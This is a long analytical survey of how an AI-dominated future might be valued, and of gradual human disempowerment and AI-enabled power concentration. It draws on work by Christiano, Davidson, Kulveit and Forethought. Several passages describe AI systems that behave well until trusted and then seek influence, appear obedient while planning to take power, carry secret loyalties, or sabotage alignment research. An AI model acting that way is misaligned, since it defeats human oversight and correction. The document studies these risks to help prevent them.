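Matthew Barnett argues the opposite in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). An AI with an odd goal could still be conscious and get satisfaction from achieving it, much as a person may from buying a luxury watch. Consciousness may not be rare either, since many people believe octopuses are conscious even though their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Barnett also expects AIs' values to resemble human ones to some degree, because AIs learn largely from human data.

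Barnett adds that a future under human control might not be especially good by utilitarian standards. People mostly spend their wealth on themselves and their families, and few want to create as many happy beings as possible. Barnett concludes that aligning AI with human preferences might be good, bad or neutral for someone who wants the universe to contain as much well-being as possible. It is much more clearly good for anyone who wants humanity to survive or who cares mainly about people alive today.

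Barnett gives good reasons to doubt that a future controlled by AIs must have zero value, but weaker reasons to think it would be as valuable as a human future. Barnett concedes that an AI can learn human ideas of what is valuable without sharing them. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. A takeover would also be evidence that the AIs' values are bad, because they would have seized power against the wishes of the people who trained them.

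*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs could become wiser and more virtuous than people and should then make most high-stakes decisions, but only if there is strong evidence that they are not scheming and they have already done well with less important decisions. AIs that seized power would have bypassed these tests. The argument therefore supports the claim that a future run by AIs could be excellent, but gives little reason to expect such a future from a takeover.

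### Humans safe on Earth while AIs use everything else

AIs could take over, leave people healthy and comfortable on Earth, and use the rest of the reachable universe for their own purposes. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that something like this is a likely result of current AI development. Superintelligent AIs would have no use for human labour, so they would have no reason to exploit people the way humans exploit farm animals. If they cared about humanity even slightly, they could give people excellent lives with the small share of resources left to them.

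This outcome would limit what people could become. The reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies, by the estimate Nesov uses, and humanity would have almost none of them. People could not grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. There would also be a limit on how long they could live, because their small store of resources would run out in the very distant future.

A commenter on Nesov's essay calls this balance fragile, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. The commenter is right if humans have to compete with every other use of each resource. But if AIs set aside a fraction of their resources for humans, a wide range of concern for humans would leave them alive without power, since a billionth is enough to keep people alive and a real share of power might take a tenth. Survival on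 an intact Earth would require more goodwill than survival alone. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a tiny concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in shelters.

A future in which AIs take over but leave people alive could score almost anywhere from 0 to 1, or below 0. If value has no ceiling, the people on Earth hardly affect the score, since even a common-sense utopia scores only 0.0001. If the AIs create a tenth of the value that is feasible, the future scores about 0.1 whether the humans live or die. If the AIs create nothing of value, it scores close to 0, and if they create vast suffering, it scores below 0.

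On a theory that puts a ceiling on value, a future in which people live comfortably on Earth might score close to the 0.8 of a common-sense utopia, provided the AIs do not cause great suffering elsewhere. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake would score it lower. Whether the outcome counts as survival also depends on the theory. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines "Surviving" as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. If value has no ceiling and the AIs waste the universe, humanity has failed to survive in this sense, even if every person is alive and well.

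How good the outcome is also depends on whether people consent and on the AIs' values. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which current human values govern the nearby region of space, and AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. The division of territory would be much the same as after Nesov's takeover, but people would have agreed to it and the distant galaxies might be full of good lives.

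### When the death toll should affect decisions

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, few decisions should depend on moderate disagreements about deaths, such as whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people in expectation, or whether it would have a 10 or 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. Either way, humans would lose power and the long-run future would probably be much worse, so preventing takeover is very important.

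The share of people a takeover would kill matters when preventing takeover puts lives at risk in another way. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of takeover by two percentage points but adds one point to the chance of an unrelated disaster that would kill everyone. If a takeover would kill 90 per cent of people in expectation, the policy saves 1.8 per cent of humanity and kills 1 per cent, in expectation. If a takeover would kill 25 per cent, the policy saves only 0.5 per cent, which is less than the 1 per cent it kills. Someone who cares only about the long run, and thinks that takeover and extinction would both lose nearly all of the future's value, would support the policy in both cases.

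Delaying AI involves a similar trade-off for people who give most weight to those alive now. Barnett expects advanced AI to bring them very large benefits. Delay would deprive them of some of these, which is harder to justify if a takeover would kill fewer people. The death toll also matters when people choose between ways of reducing harm. Greenblatt points out that some measures, possibly including defences against engineered pandemics, could save lives without stopping an eventual takeover. Such measures are valuable mainly if the survivors would go on to live well rather than be killed by the AIs anyway.

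## Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of civilisation without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that ordinary competition could be enough to cause this, as companies, governments and media outlets replace people with AI one task at a time. They published a version that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

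The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from the idea that large institutions roughly serve human interests, partly because they have to. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, and institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, accept rules and pay attention. *Gradual disempowerment*, a career-focused summary of the problem by 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that economies and governments also produce wars and pollution, but adds that population, wealth and life expectancy have still grown enormously.

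The argument has five steps.

- Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them.
- AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes much of that dependence.
- Competition penalises companies and states that keep people involved anyway.
- Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to defend their influence in others.
- Eventually people can no longer reverse the loss.

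None of these steps requires AI systems to deceive anyone or to want power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario without giving it a probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out.

### The economy

Employees have bargaining power because employers can't easily do without them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how large white-collar firms might stop needing them. A firm first hires fewer graduates, because AI can do entry-level work. As the systems improve, it stops hiring juniors, and then uses a recession or a bad quarter to lay off those it has. It lays off managers next, and a few boards eventually replace the chief executive too. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a firm that keeps its junior staff out of loyalty pays more for worse work and loses business to rivals.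 Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow the process, and they call the firm with no human employees the most speculative part of their account.

Competition with AI could push wages below subsistence. Drago and Laine cite Matthew Barnett's point that people have to eat, whereas AI systems have no such minimum cost. Customers might still prefer humans for some jobs, such as teaching, but Drago and Laine reply that schools would still need funding. A state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to provide it, and parents without an income can't pay for schools themselves.

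The main objection to the economic part of the argument is that people who lose their wages may still own property. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If they do earn wages, those wages might fall to subsistence level because it is easy to make more computer hardware, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50 per cent. A small fraction of people would own most of the wealth, but humans as a whole would still own the economy.

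Ownership gives people influence only if they can direct what they own. Suppose two groups of investors start with equal wealth. The cautious group insists on understanding what its AI systems do and earns 5 per cent a year. The other group leaves every decision to AI and earns 8 per cent. After 50 years, the cautious group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about a fifth. Davidson argues that owners can delegate everything without losing out, since an AI could make as much money as possible unsupervised and still hand over the profits. That is true if the AI reliably serves its owner, but if it does so only approximately, the investors who grow richest are those who know least about how their money is used.

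### Culture

Until now, no culture could stray far from what people need, because a group whose beliefs led its members to starve or stop working would lose out to other groups. Davidson credits Kulveit and colleagues with noticing that this limit disappears once AI does the work. A movement that wanted humanity to die out, for example, could remain rich and productive while its followers dwindled.

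Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce a growing share of what people read, watch and listen to, some of which may exploit psychological weaknesses. Media companies already compete for attention, and 80,000 Hours describes how one that began by making its entertainment more addictive could end up with a technology for political persuasion. AI's effect on what people believe matters here because people who have come to like their dependence on AI are less likely to resist it.

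Davidson replies that people would still be the audience. If they have most of the money, producers have to make what they want, and people have strong instincts against dying. Those who became addicted to AI content would visibly do badly, while those who chose more carefully would gain status, and others would copy them. This correction is plausible for harms people can see in their neighbours, but it is less likely to work on a harm everyone shares, such as a general loss of interest in politics. The argument also assumes that people still have money, so the cultural objection depends on the economic one.

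### The state

Rentier states, of which oil producers are the best known, already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. They often suffer from the "resource curse", in which countries rich in natural resources grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. One cause is that their rulers gain little from schools, courts or healthy workers. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies that get their income from AI would lose their incentive to invest in people.

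But oil states differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since then. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear losing power.

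Norway did better than either. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not.

Drago and Laine give several reasons why AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army, but AI and robots might do all of these jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. And if Oman's rulers are generous because they fear revolt, automated surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear. Drago and Laine compare the change with the Bronze Age, when scarce metal let a small elite of charioteers dominate the battlefield. Power spread more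 widely once there was enough iron to arm whole infantries, but AI weapons could concentrate it again.

Norway is evidence that the curse is not inevitable. Many rich democracies would enter an AI economy as Norway entered the oil age, with working courts and competitive elections. Governments also look after pensioners, who produce little taxable income but have votes that politicians compete for. Drago and Laine answer that few states are as well governed as Norway, and that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that did not. Elections also depend on officials, courts and soldiers to enforce the results. If AI systems fill those posts, elections matter only as long as the systems, and whoever commands them, respect the results.

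AI might also strengthen citizens. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, follows legislation on their behalf and warns them when a policy would harm them. This would solve a real problem, since Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to draft and interpret laws that few people understand. But a truthful AI could tell a citizen that the government was ignoring her without giving the government any reason to stop. Davidson also accepts that a society might choose not to build such representatives even if it could.

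It is harder to see how the people at the top would lose power. Davidson argues that if AI systems are aligned, a few dozen leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask the systems for honest warnings and agree to limit competition. Ordinary people might lose all influence, but an identifiable group would then be in control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technical success at alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

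Davidson also makes the best case he can for the opposite view, and finds it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, some 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models. Slightly misaligned systems give their users a competitive advantage. People adopt beliefs that justify using these systems, such as that AI preferences deserve respect or that the distant future doesn't matter, and come to prefer AIs that play down the danger. With so many companies and blocs, a handful of leaders could not just agree to stop. The scenario depends on AI that is imperfectly aligned but does not seek power, the situation in which he thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive.

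### How one loss leads to another

Suppose AI companies come to provide a large share of a country's tax revenue. The government depends on them more than on taxes on its citizens' wages, so it relaxes the rules on automation. Companies replace more workers, and unions lose the members and money they once used to influence elections. Much of the media relies on the same AI companies for software and advertising and presents the change as natural, so voters ask for fewer limits on automation. The government then automates its own offices, which makes it even less dependent on its people and makes it easier to relax the rules again.

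Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of economic power influencing politics and culture. Such influence between institutions can also help people. For example, voters who have lost their wages can elect a government that taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to make up for another shifts the burden onto the first. People without wages would have only their votes left, and would depend more on the state being responsive just as the state came to need them less.

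*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that would worsen the loss of control but leave out feedback that would slow it. How people interpret a change can alter its course. A healthy bank may fail because its customers expect it to, and similarly, a public that expects to lose control may organise before it does. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. Resistance is likely to work best early, though, while strikes can still stop production and soldiers can still refuse orders.

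### Goals that are easy to measure and harms that accumulate

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an earlier account of gradual loss of control, argues that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, because it can try many strategies and keep those that score well. It is easier to measure whether an argument persuades someone than whether it helps them find the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than to prevent crime. As AI systems take on more of society's work, they get better at pursuing these measures, and better scores stop giving people what they wanted. The police may reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Investors may own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world.

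In Drago and Laine's account, powerful institutions stop serving people because they have no incentive to. Christiano adds that an institution may be trying to serve people and fail because it judges its success by measures that no longer track what they used to, and restoring the incentive would not be enough to fix that.

The second part of Christiano's essay describes a more violent ending. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so won them more responsibility. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause many automated systems to fail at once, when people could no longer manage without them. The ending could also be quiet, with a general giving an order one day and finding that nothing happens. Either ending would turn gradual disempowerment into something close to an AI takeover.

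The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms interact until society passes a critical threshold. In her scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights together wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. People often treat these harms as ethical or social problems, separate from existential risk.

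Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear an AI-run economy that may work extremely well but have little need for people. Blackouts, bank failures and disorder would suggest that Kasirzadeh's scenario was under way, but gradual disempowerment could coincide with record growth and good public services. If people could rebuild after the collapse, it would also count as a recoverable catastrophe.

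### Whether people would notice in time

Slow change should be easier to correct than a coup, and if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. Davidson argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them respond. He therefore thinks that much of the work on it can wait, but that work on takeovers and coups is needed now.

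Christiano doubts that people would ever agree that something had gone wrong. For a while, they would in fact be getting richer. Intellectuals would disagree about whether AI systems were serving worse purposes than shareholders and corrupt officials already do, and popular movements for reform would be poorly directed. Some countries might slow down anyway, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Even if all countries have an interest in stopping, they may not stop, because each does better in the short run by carrying on while the others stop.

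Davidson also replies that imperfect alignment may not last. Societies would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem, at more than a hundred times human speed, while the disempowerment was still unfolding. Fairly well-aligned systems would make their successors better aligned, which would end the disempowerment, while badly aligned ones might sabotage the research, and the danger would then be a takeover. Gradual disempowerment requires a situation between these two to last for years. That could happen if companies could build honest AI but their customers preferred flattering AI.

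### Evidence on work and delegation

Companies have started to delegate work to AI, though unevenly. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports an MIT working group's study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, based on interviews with managers, technical leaders and workers. Where companies used generative AI, people did less of a task themselves and spent more time supervising the AI. Some customer service staff, for instance, had moved from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot's conversations. The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required, and large differences in how companies chose to use the same kind of technology.

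Those differences are some evidence against the claim that competition forces every firm to use AI in the same way. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have substantial discretion over how AI changes jobs. But the firms were large and most of the projects were new, and a cautious firm is unlikely to suffer much for its caution until its rivals' systems work well. Competitive pressure may be growing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Agentic AI Adoption Is Outpacing Corporate Redesign, MIT SMR–BCG Study Finds* reports that a survey of more than 2,100 executives found companies were adopting AI agents faster than they had adopted earlier generative AI.

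Supervision keeps people in control only if they do it well. In an August 2026 position paper described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention. Long use of automation may also erode the skills they need to catch its mistakes. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on a workplace survey, reports that employees who used AI daily were the most likely to describe signs of this, such as deferring to its output and finding tasks harder to do alone. The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, since people who find a task hard may use AI more often.

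Layoff figures are harder to interpret. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reports that employers cited AI in 10 per cent of job cuts in February 2026. But there had been no broad collapse in jobs, and some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Layoff counts also miss the first stage of automation that Drago and Laine expect, in which firms hire fewer people without dismissing anyone.

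Another MIT study suggests that AI may change many jobs steadily and at the same time. Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work* reports that researchers used more than 17,000 workers' evaluations of AI on over 3,000 text-based tasks and found broad improvement without sudden jumps. Steady improvement gives people more warning, as Davidson hopes, but its breadth leaves displaced workers fewer kinds of office work to move into.

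All this evidence concerns the first stages of the argument, and almost none of it concerns political influence. A lawyer who supervises an AI instead of writing contracts may have as much say in an election as before. To test the later steps, researchers would need to check whether governments become less responsive to citizens as AI replaces citizens' labour. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of average government revenue in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so a change in the sources of revenue would show only that governments had a stronger incentive to neglect people.

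### From comfortable dependence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may still live well, perhaps better than anyone does today. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs. The rich and powerless world at the start of this report is an example of relative disempowerment, and people could easily mistake it for success.

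Among the more pleasant outcomes, 80,000 Hours imagines people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly, or freely choosing to leave the future to AI descendants they consider worthy. Davidson goes further, arguing that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake because humans are selfish and often incompetent. Anyone who values self-government would still want to know whether people chose the arrangement and can end it.

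In less happy versions, people survive but can't change their place in society. Drago and Laine describe a world where a person's position depends on what their family owned before AI replaced labour. Someone might be powerful, for example, because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. In a worse version, the owners of AI form a permanent aristocracy with almost unlimited power. 80,000 Hours considers futures in which systems without consciousness gradually replace people, or digital agents compete so fiercely that little of value survives.

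Gradual disempowerment could lead to extinction without anyone intending it. If the economy no longer needs people, the land, energy and water that keep them alive may be more valuable for other uses, and people without money or political power could not hold on to them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that humans would probably not survive long after giving up control. Davidson asks for more concrete examples of these economic pressures, such as an incentive to stop growing food, and for an estimate of how strong they are. His request is fair, because feeding everyone might take only a tiny part of a vastly larger economy. In that case, as with a takeover, survival may depend on whether those in control care about people even slightly.

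Disempowerment becomes permanent when people have no other way to get their work done and the AI systems doing it are collectively able and willing to stop them from taking it back. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom humanity has delegated its work. In that scenario, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI, and most of the AIs would not want to go back.

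People might lose the ability to take back control from AI systems well before any system resisted them. A country that dismissed its AI administrators while it still had experienced officials would become poorer and less efficient for a time. After a generation, nobody might know how to run the power grid or the tax system, and dismissing the AI administrators could cause a famine. Voters could then sensibly choose to keep them, even with the legal right to remove them. AI systems that would train their human replacements when asked could preserve people's ability to take back control, but a country that paid for this training would bear an expense that its rivals could avoid.

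## Entrenched rule by a small group

AI systems that did exactly what people told them could still leave most of humanity powerless if only a few people gave the orders. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define this outcome as one in which a single actor or small group gains power through AI, uses it to severely disempower most people, and entrenches the result in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

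This outcome differs from ordinary inequality because it is entrenched. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar of Forethought notes that the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Billionaires and autocrats also lose their positions to competitors, voters, plotters and old age.

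Entrenched rule by a small group differs from an AI takeover in that the AI systems obey the people meant to direct them instead of acting against them. The difference may be hard to see at the time. Hadshar's post *New 80k problem profile* reports the objection that most takeovers would involve both humans and AIs seeking power. Another objection is that it hardly matters who wins, because most of the future's value is lost either way. That depends on what the winners want, and human rulers might at least care about other people.

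Under extreme power concentration, particular people make the decisions, whereas the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires no coordinated power-seeking and may leave no human in charge.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, treats this dependence as one of the main checks on power. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who wants to seize power must persuade many people to break the law, and each of them must believe enough others will join in.

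Large projects also need many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours says Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Someone who could do such work with AI would no longer have to convince a workforce that the project was acceptable.

Dictators also face a trade-off between loyalty and competence. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that a general who can win a war is also well placed to mount a coup, so dictators have often preferred mediocre subordinates and governed badly as a result. AI could ease the trade-off by monitoring subordinates more closely or by replacing them. A regime whose subordinates were both loyal and capable would be harder to overthrow than most past dictatorships.

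Someone could seize power without first automating everything. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup because they kept other forces from intervening. After a coup, the new ruler could replace more people with AI, including the allies who helped, which would make strikes much less effective.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Institutions might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to their leaders. Forethought imagines an army that buys autonomous robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. A popular president might similarly demand that AI systems across the executive branch put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Neither scenario requires anyone to be planning a coup when the systems are deployed.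 Leaders have legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify what an AI should do when courts and presidents disagree about what is legal. Human soldiers face the same problem, but they decide individually, and some refuse to obey.

AI systems might also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve their institution while working for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about executives at leading AI companies. Inserting a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent system currently takes a lot of skilled work, which makes it hard to hide from colleagues. If AI did most of the research, fewer people could notice, and one generation of compromised systems could pass the loyalty to the next. This could happen long before an army or ministry bought any of them.

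Nobody knows whether methods for hiding an AI's secret loyalties will improve faster than methods for detecting them. Inspectors would be at a disadvantage if they had weaker AI than the company they were inspecting or could not see its training data. Forethought therefore considers the danger greatest when one developer is far ahead of everyone else.

A few people might also gain exclusive access to the strongest AI, even if governments and armies had deployed very little of it. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, automated research could widen the leader's advantage, and a government could merge rival projects for security reasons. Inside each organisation, executives or officials might restrict dangerous capabilities to themselves, and fewer researchers would need access once AI did the research.

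The AI hardware industry is already concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures indicate where somebody could gain control, but they are not evidence that anyone has it, because the companies still check one another and none of them commands an army.

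Each of these dangers makes the others worse. AI openly loyal to a company's chief executive could build secret loyalties into the company's products, which could then give everyone else worse advice. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan how to put loyal systems into the army. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the government-appointed head of a national AI project replaces its researchers with obedient AI, comes to distrust the Pentagon, and eventually declares himself head of state.

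AI systems that only appeared obedient could help a human seize power and later take it for themselves. A coup leader who suspected this might hesitate to rely on AI at all, so doubts about alignment give some protection against coups.

### Slower routes

A small group could come to rule without a coup. Automation could weaken governments' incentives to serve their citizens, and the owners of AI could become rich enough to bypass institutions. 80,000 Hours also describes a country or company outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world economy and grows by 20 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It would have 99 per cent of the world economy after about 37 years, but it would have to keep its advantage throughout while other countries tried to copy its technology. Hadshar calls all the economic routes speculative.

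Hadshar's main example is a fictional American company, Apex AI, that is the first to automate AI research. The government, afraid of China, brings all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives could seize control of the council but don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and determine what information the other members see. No law has changed, and most people see little to worry about, partly because the AI advisers they rely on come from Apex or its largest competitor.

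Economic and political routes can support each other, because wealth pays for lobbying and political power protects wealth. The people getting poorer might not be able to organise if AI progress was fast and secret. But a group that took over one institution, even the world's most powerful government, would still not make all the important decisions about the future. A group following the slow route would need many more years of success, during which its rivals could react.

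### How likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most specific estimate, a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold, the scenarios in which they do add about 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability that so few people end up in control.

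According to nonplus, heads of government are involved in most of this risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy moving ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders act alone add up to about 8 per cent, because their government could notice their growing power and step in.

An event in June 2026 supports this reasoning about companies. Gunitsky recounts that the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic complied by shutting the models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls. But the government knew about those models. If a company hid how capable its systems were, or sold the government systems with secret loyalties, the government might not notice the danger in time.

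These figures combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. They also depend heavily on the threshold. A ruling party of 500 people would not count, but it could meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, which could therefore be more likely than 23 per cent on the same assumptions.

### What could make such rule permanent

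Past regimes have ended for reasons that AI might remove. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) discuss three of these reasons: foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems could continue to pursue a ruler's goals after the ruler died, and might detect and suppress new movements while they were small. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI with human-level general abilities would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

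*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that constitutions and scriptures can last for centuries partly because people can copy them exactly. Their meaning still changes, because each generation of judges and priests reads them differently. A regime run by AI could keep the interpretation fixed too, by storing the original AI system, asking it how the constitution applied to each new case, and replacing any AI system in use that departed from its answers.

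Digital storage makes exact copying possible because errors in one copy can be corrected using the others. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of developing an error in a particular place before the next check. If the regime then corrects every copy to match the majority, an error survives only if at least two copies are wrong in that place, a chance of about three in a million. With seven copies, at least four have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about one in 30 billion. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent, so a regime would want to keep the copies far apart.

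An AI system's behaviour is harder to preserve than a file. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI will never help it trample other countries. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. But developers already find it hard to steer AI behaviour, and preserving that behaviour over many generations of systems would presumably be harder. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its goals intact, the chance of the original goals lasting 100 generations would be only about 37 per cent.

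A regime could test each new system against the stored original instead of against its immediate predecessor, so that small departures didn't accumulate. The original might then have to judge a system far more capable than itself. A regime with no rivals could avoid this problem by no longer improving its AI, but it would give up the benefits of better systems. It would also give up the ability to change its AI's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for correcting dangerous mistakes.

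Advanced AI might also let rulers make commitments they could not later revoke. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a promise to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation also harms the country that made the promise. Such a commitment could deter outsiders from removing a regime they were strong enough to defeat.

A group with a temporary lead in AI could make that lead permanent by reaching the resources beyond Earth first. If territory in space was easier to defend than to attack, latecomers might never dislodge the group, even if they became richer. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear whether such first-mover advantages exist. An advantage for defenders would also protect any free society that had settled its own territory in time, so it would make one group's rule permanent only where that group had arrived first.

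The argument that lock-in is feasible is much stronger than the argument that it is likely. One proponent conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”* that an earlier discussion of stable societies was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues' paper supplies much of the missing analysis, but a ruler able to lock in the future would still have to choose to do so. Many attempts to shape the distant future lose their effect over time, and a ruler might change their mind or fall out with a co-ruler before making anything permanent.

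### Why automated rule might fail

Rulers who replace their subordinates with AI may come to depend on the engineers who maintain it. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with Bruce Schneier, calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes abandoned or replaced them. A ruler can't judge highly technical work, and engineers could delay a warning or change which threats the system reports. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers exemptions from conscription and subsidised their mortgages to persuade them to stay.

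Most autocracies cannot build leading AI systems and would have to rent them. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate its flagship data centre under American law. A ruler who relies on rented AI is better protected from local officials but more vulnerable to a foreign government.

Officials may also resist before AI replaces them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

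These are strong reasons to doubt that today's autocrats can automate their regimes safely. They are weaker for the scenarios Forethought describes, in which AI can maintain and improve itself. Gunitsky assumes that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent researcher who disagrees. Dependence on engineers might also only change who rules, since 20 engineers who could blind a dictator might become the small group themselves. Dependence on foreign suppliers would concentrate power in the countries with the best AI.

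AI can also help the opposition. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) similarly disputes the idea that AI guarantees effective repression. Exposing corruption threatens a ruler only if somebody can act on it, so this protection is most useful while rulers still need soldiers, judges and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.

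Power might also stay distributed without any special effort. 80,000 Hours suggests that self-improving AI might give its developer only a small lead, or that ordinary regulation might be enough to share the gains. Nearly everyone who is powerful today would lose if another group took control, so legislators, generals and rival companies have a reason to cooperate to prevent it. However, a leader who fears that someone else will seize power may try to seize it first.

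### How bad it would be

The worst forms of entrenched rule are tyrannies. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and a small group with obedient AI could commit atrocities with even less human help. People willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish, and little would stop well-meaning rulers from disregarding other people's interests when those became inconvenient. A permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction because its victims would have no prospect of liberation.

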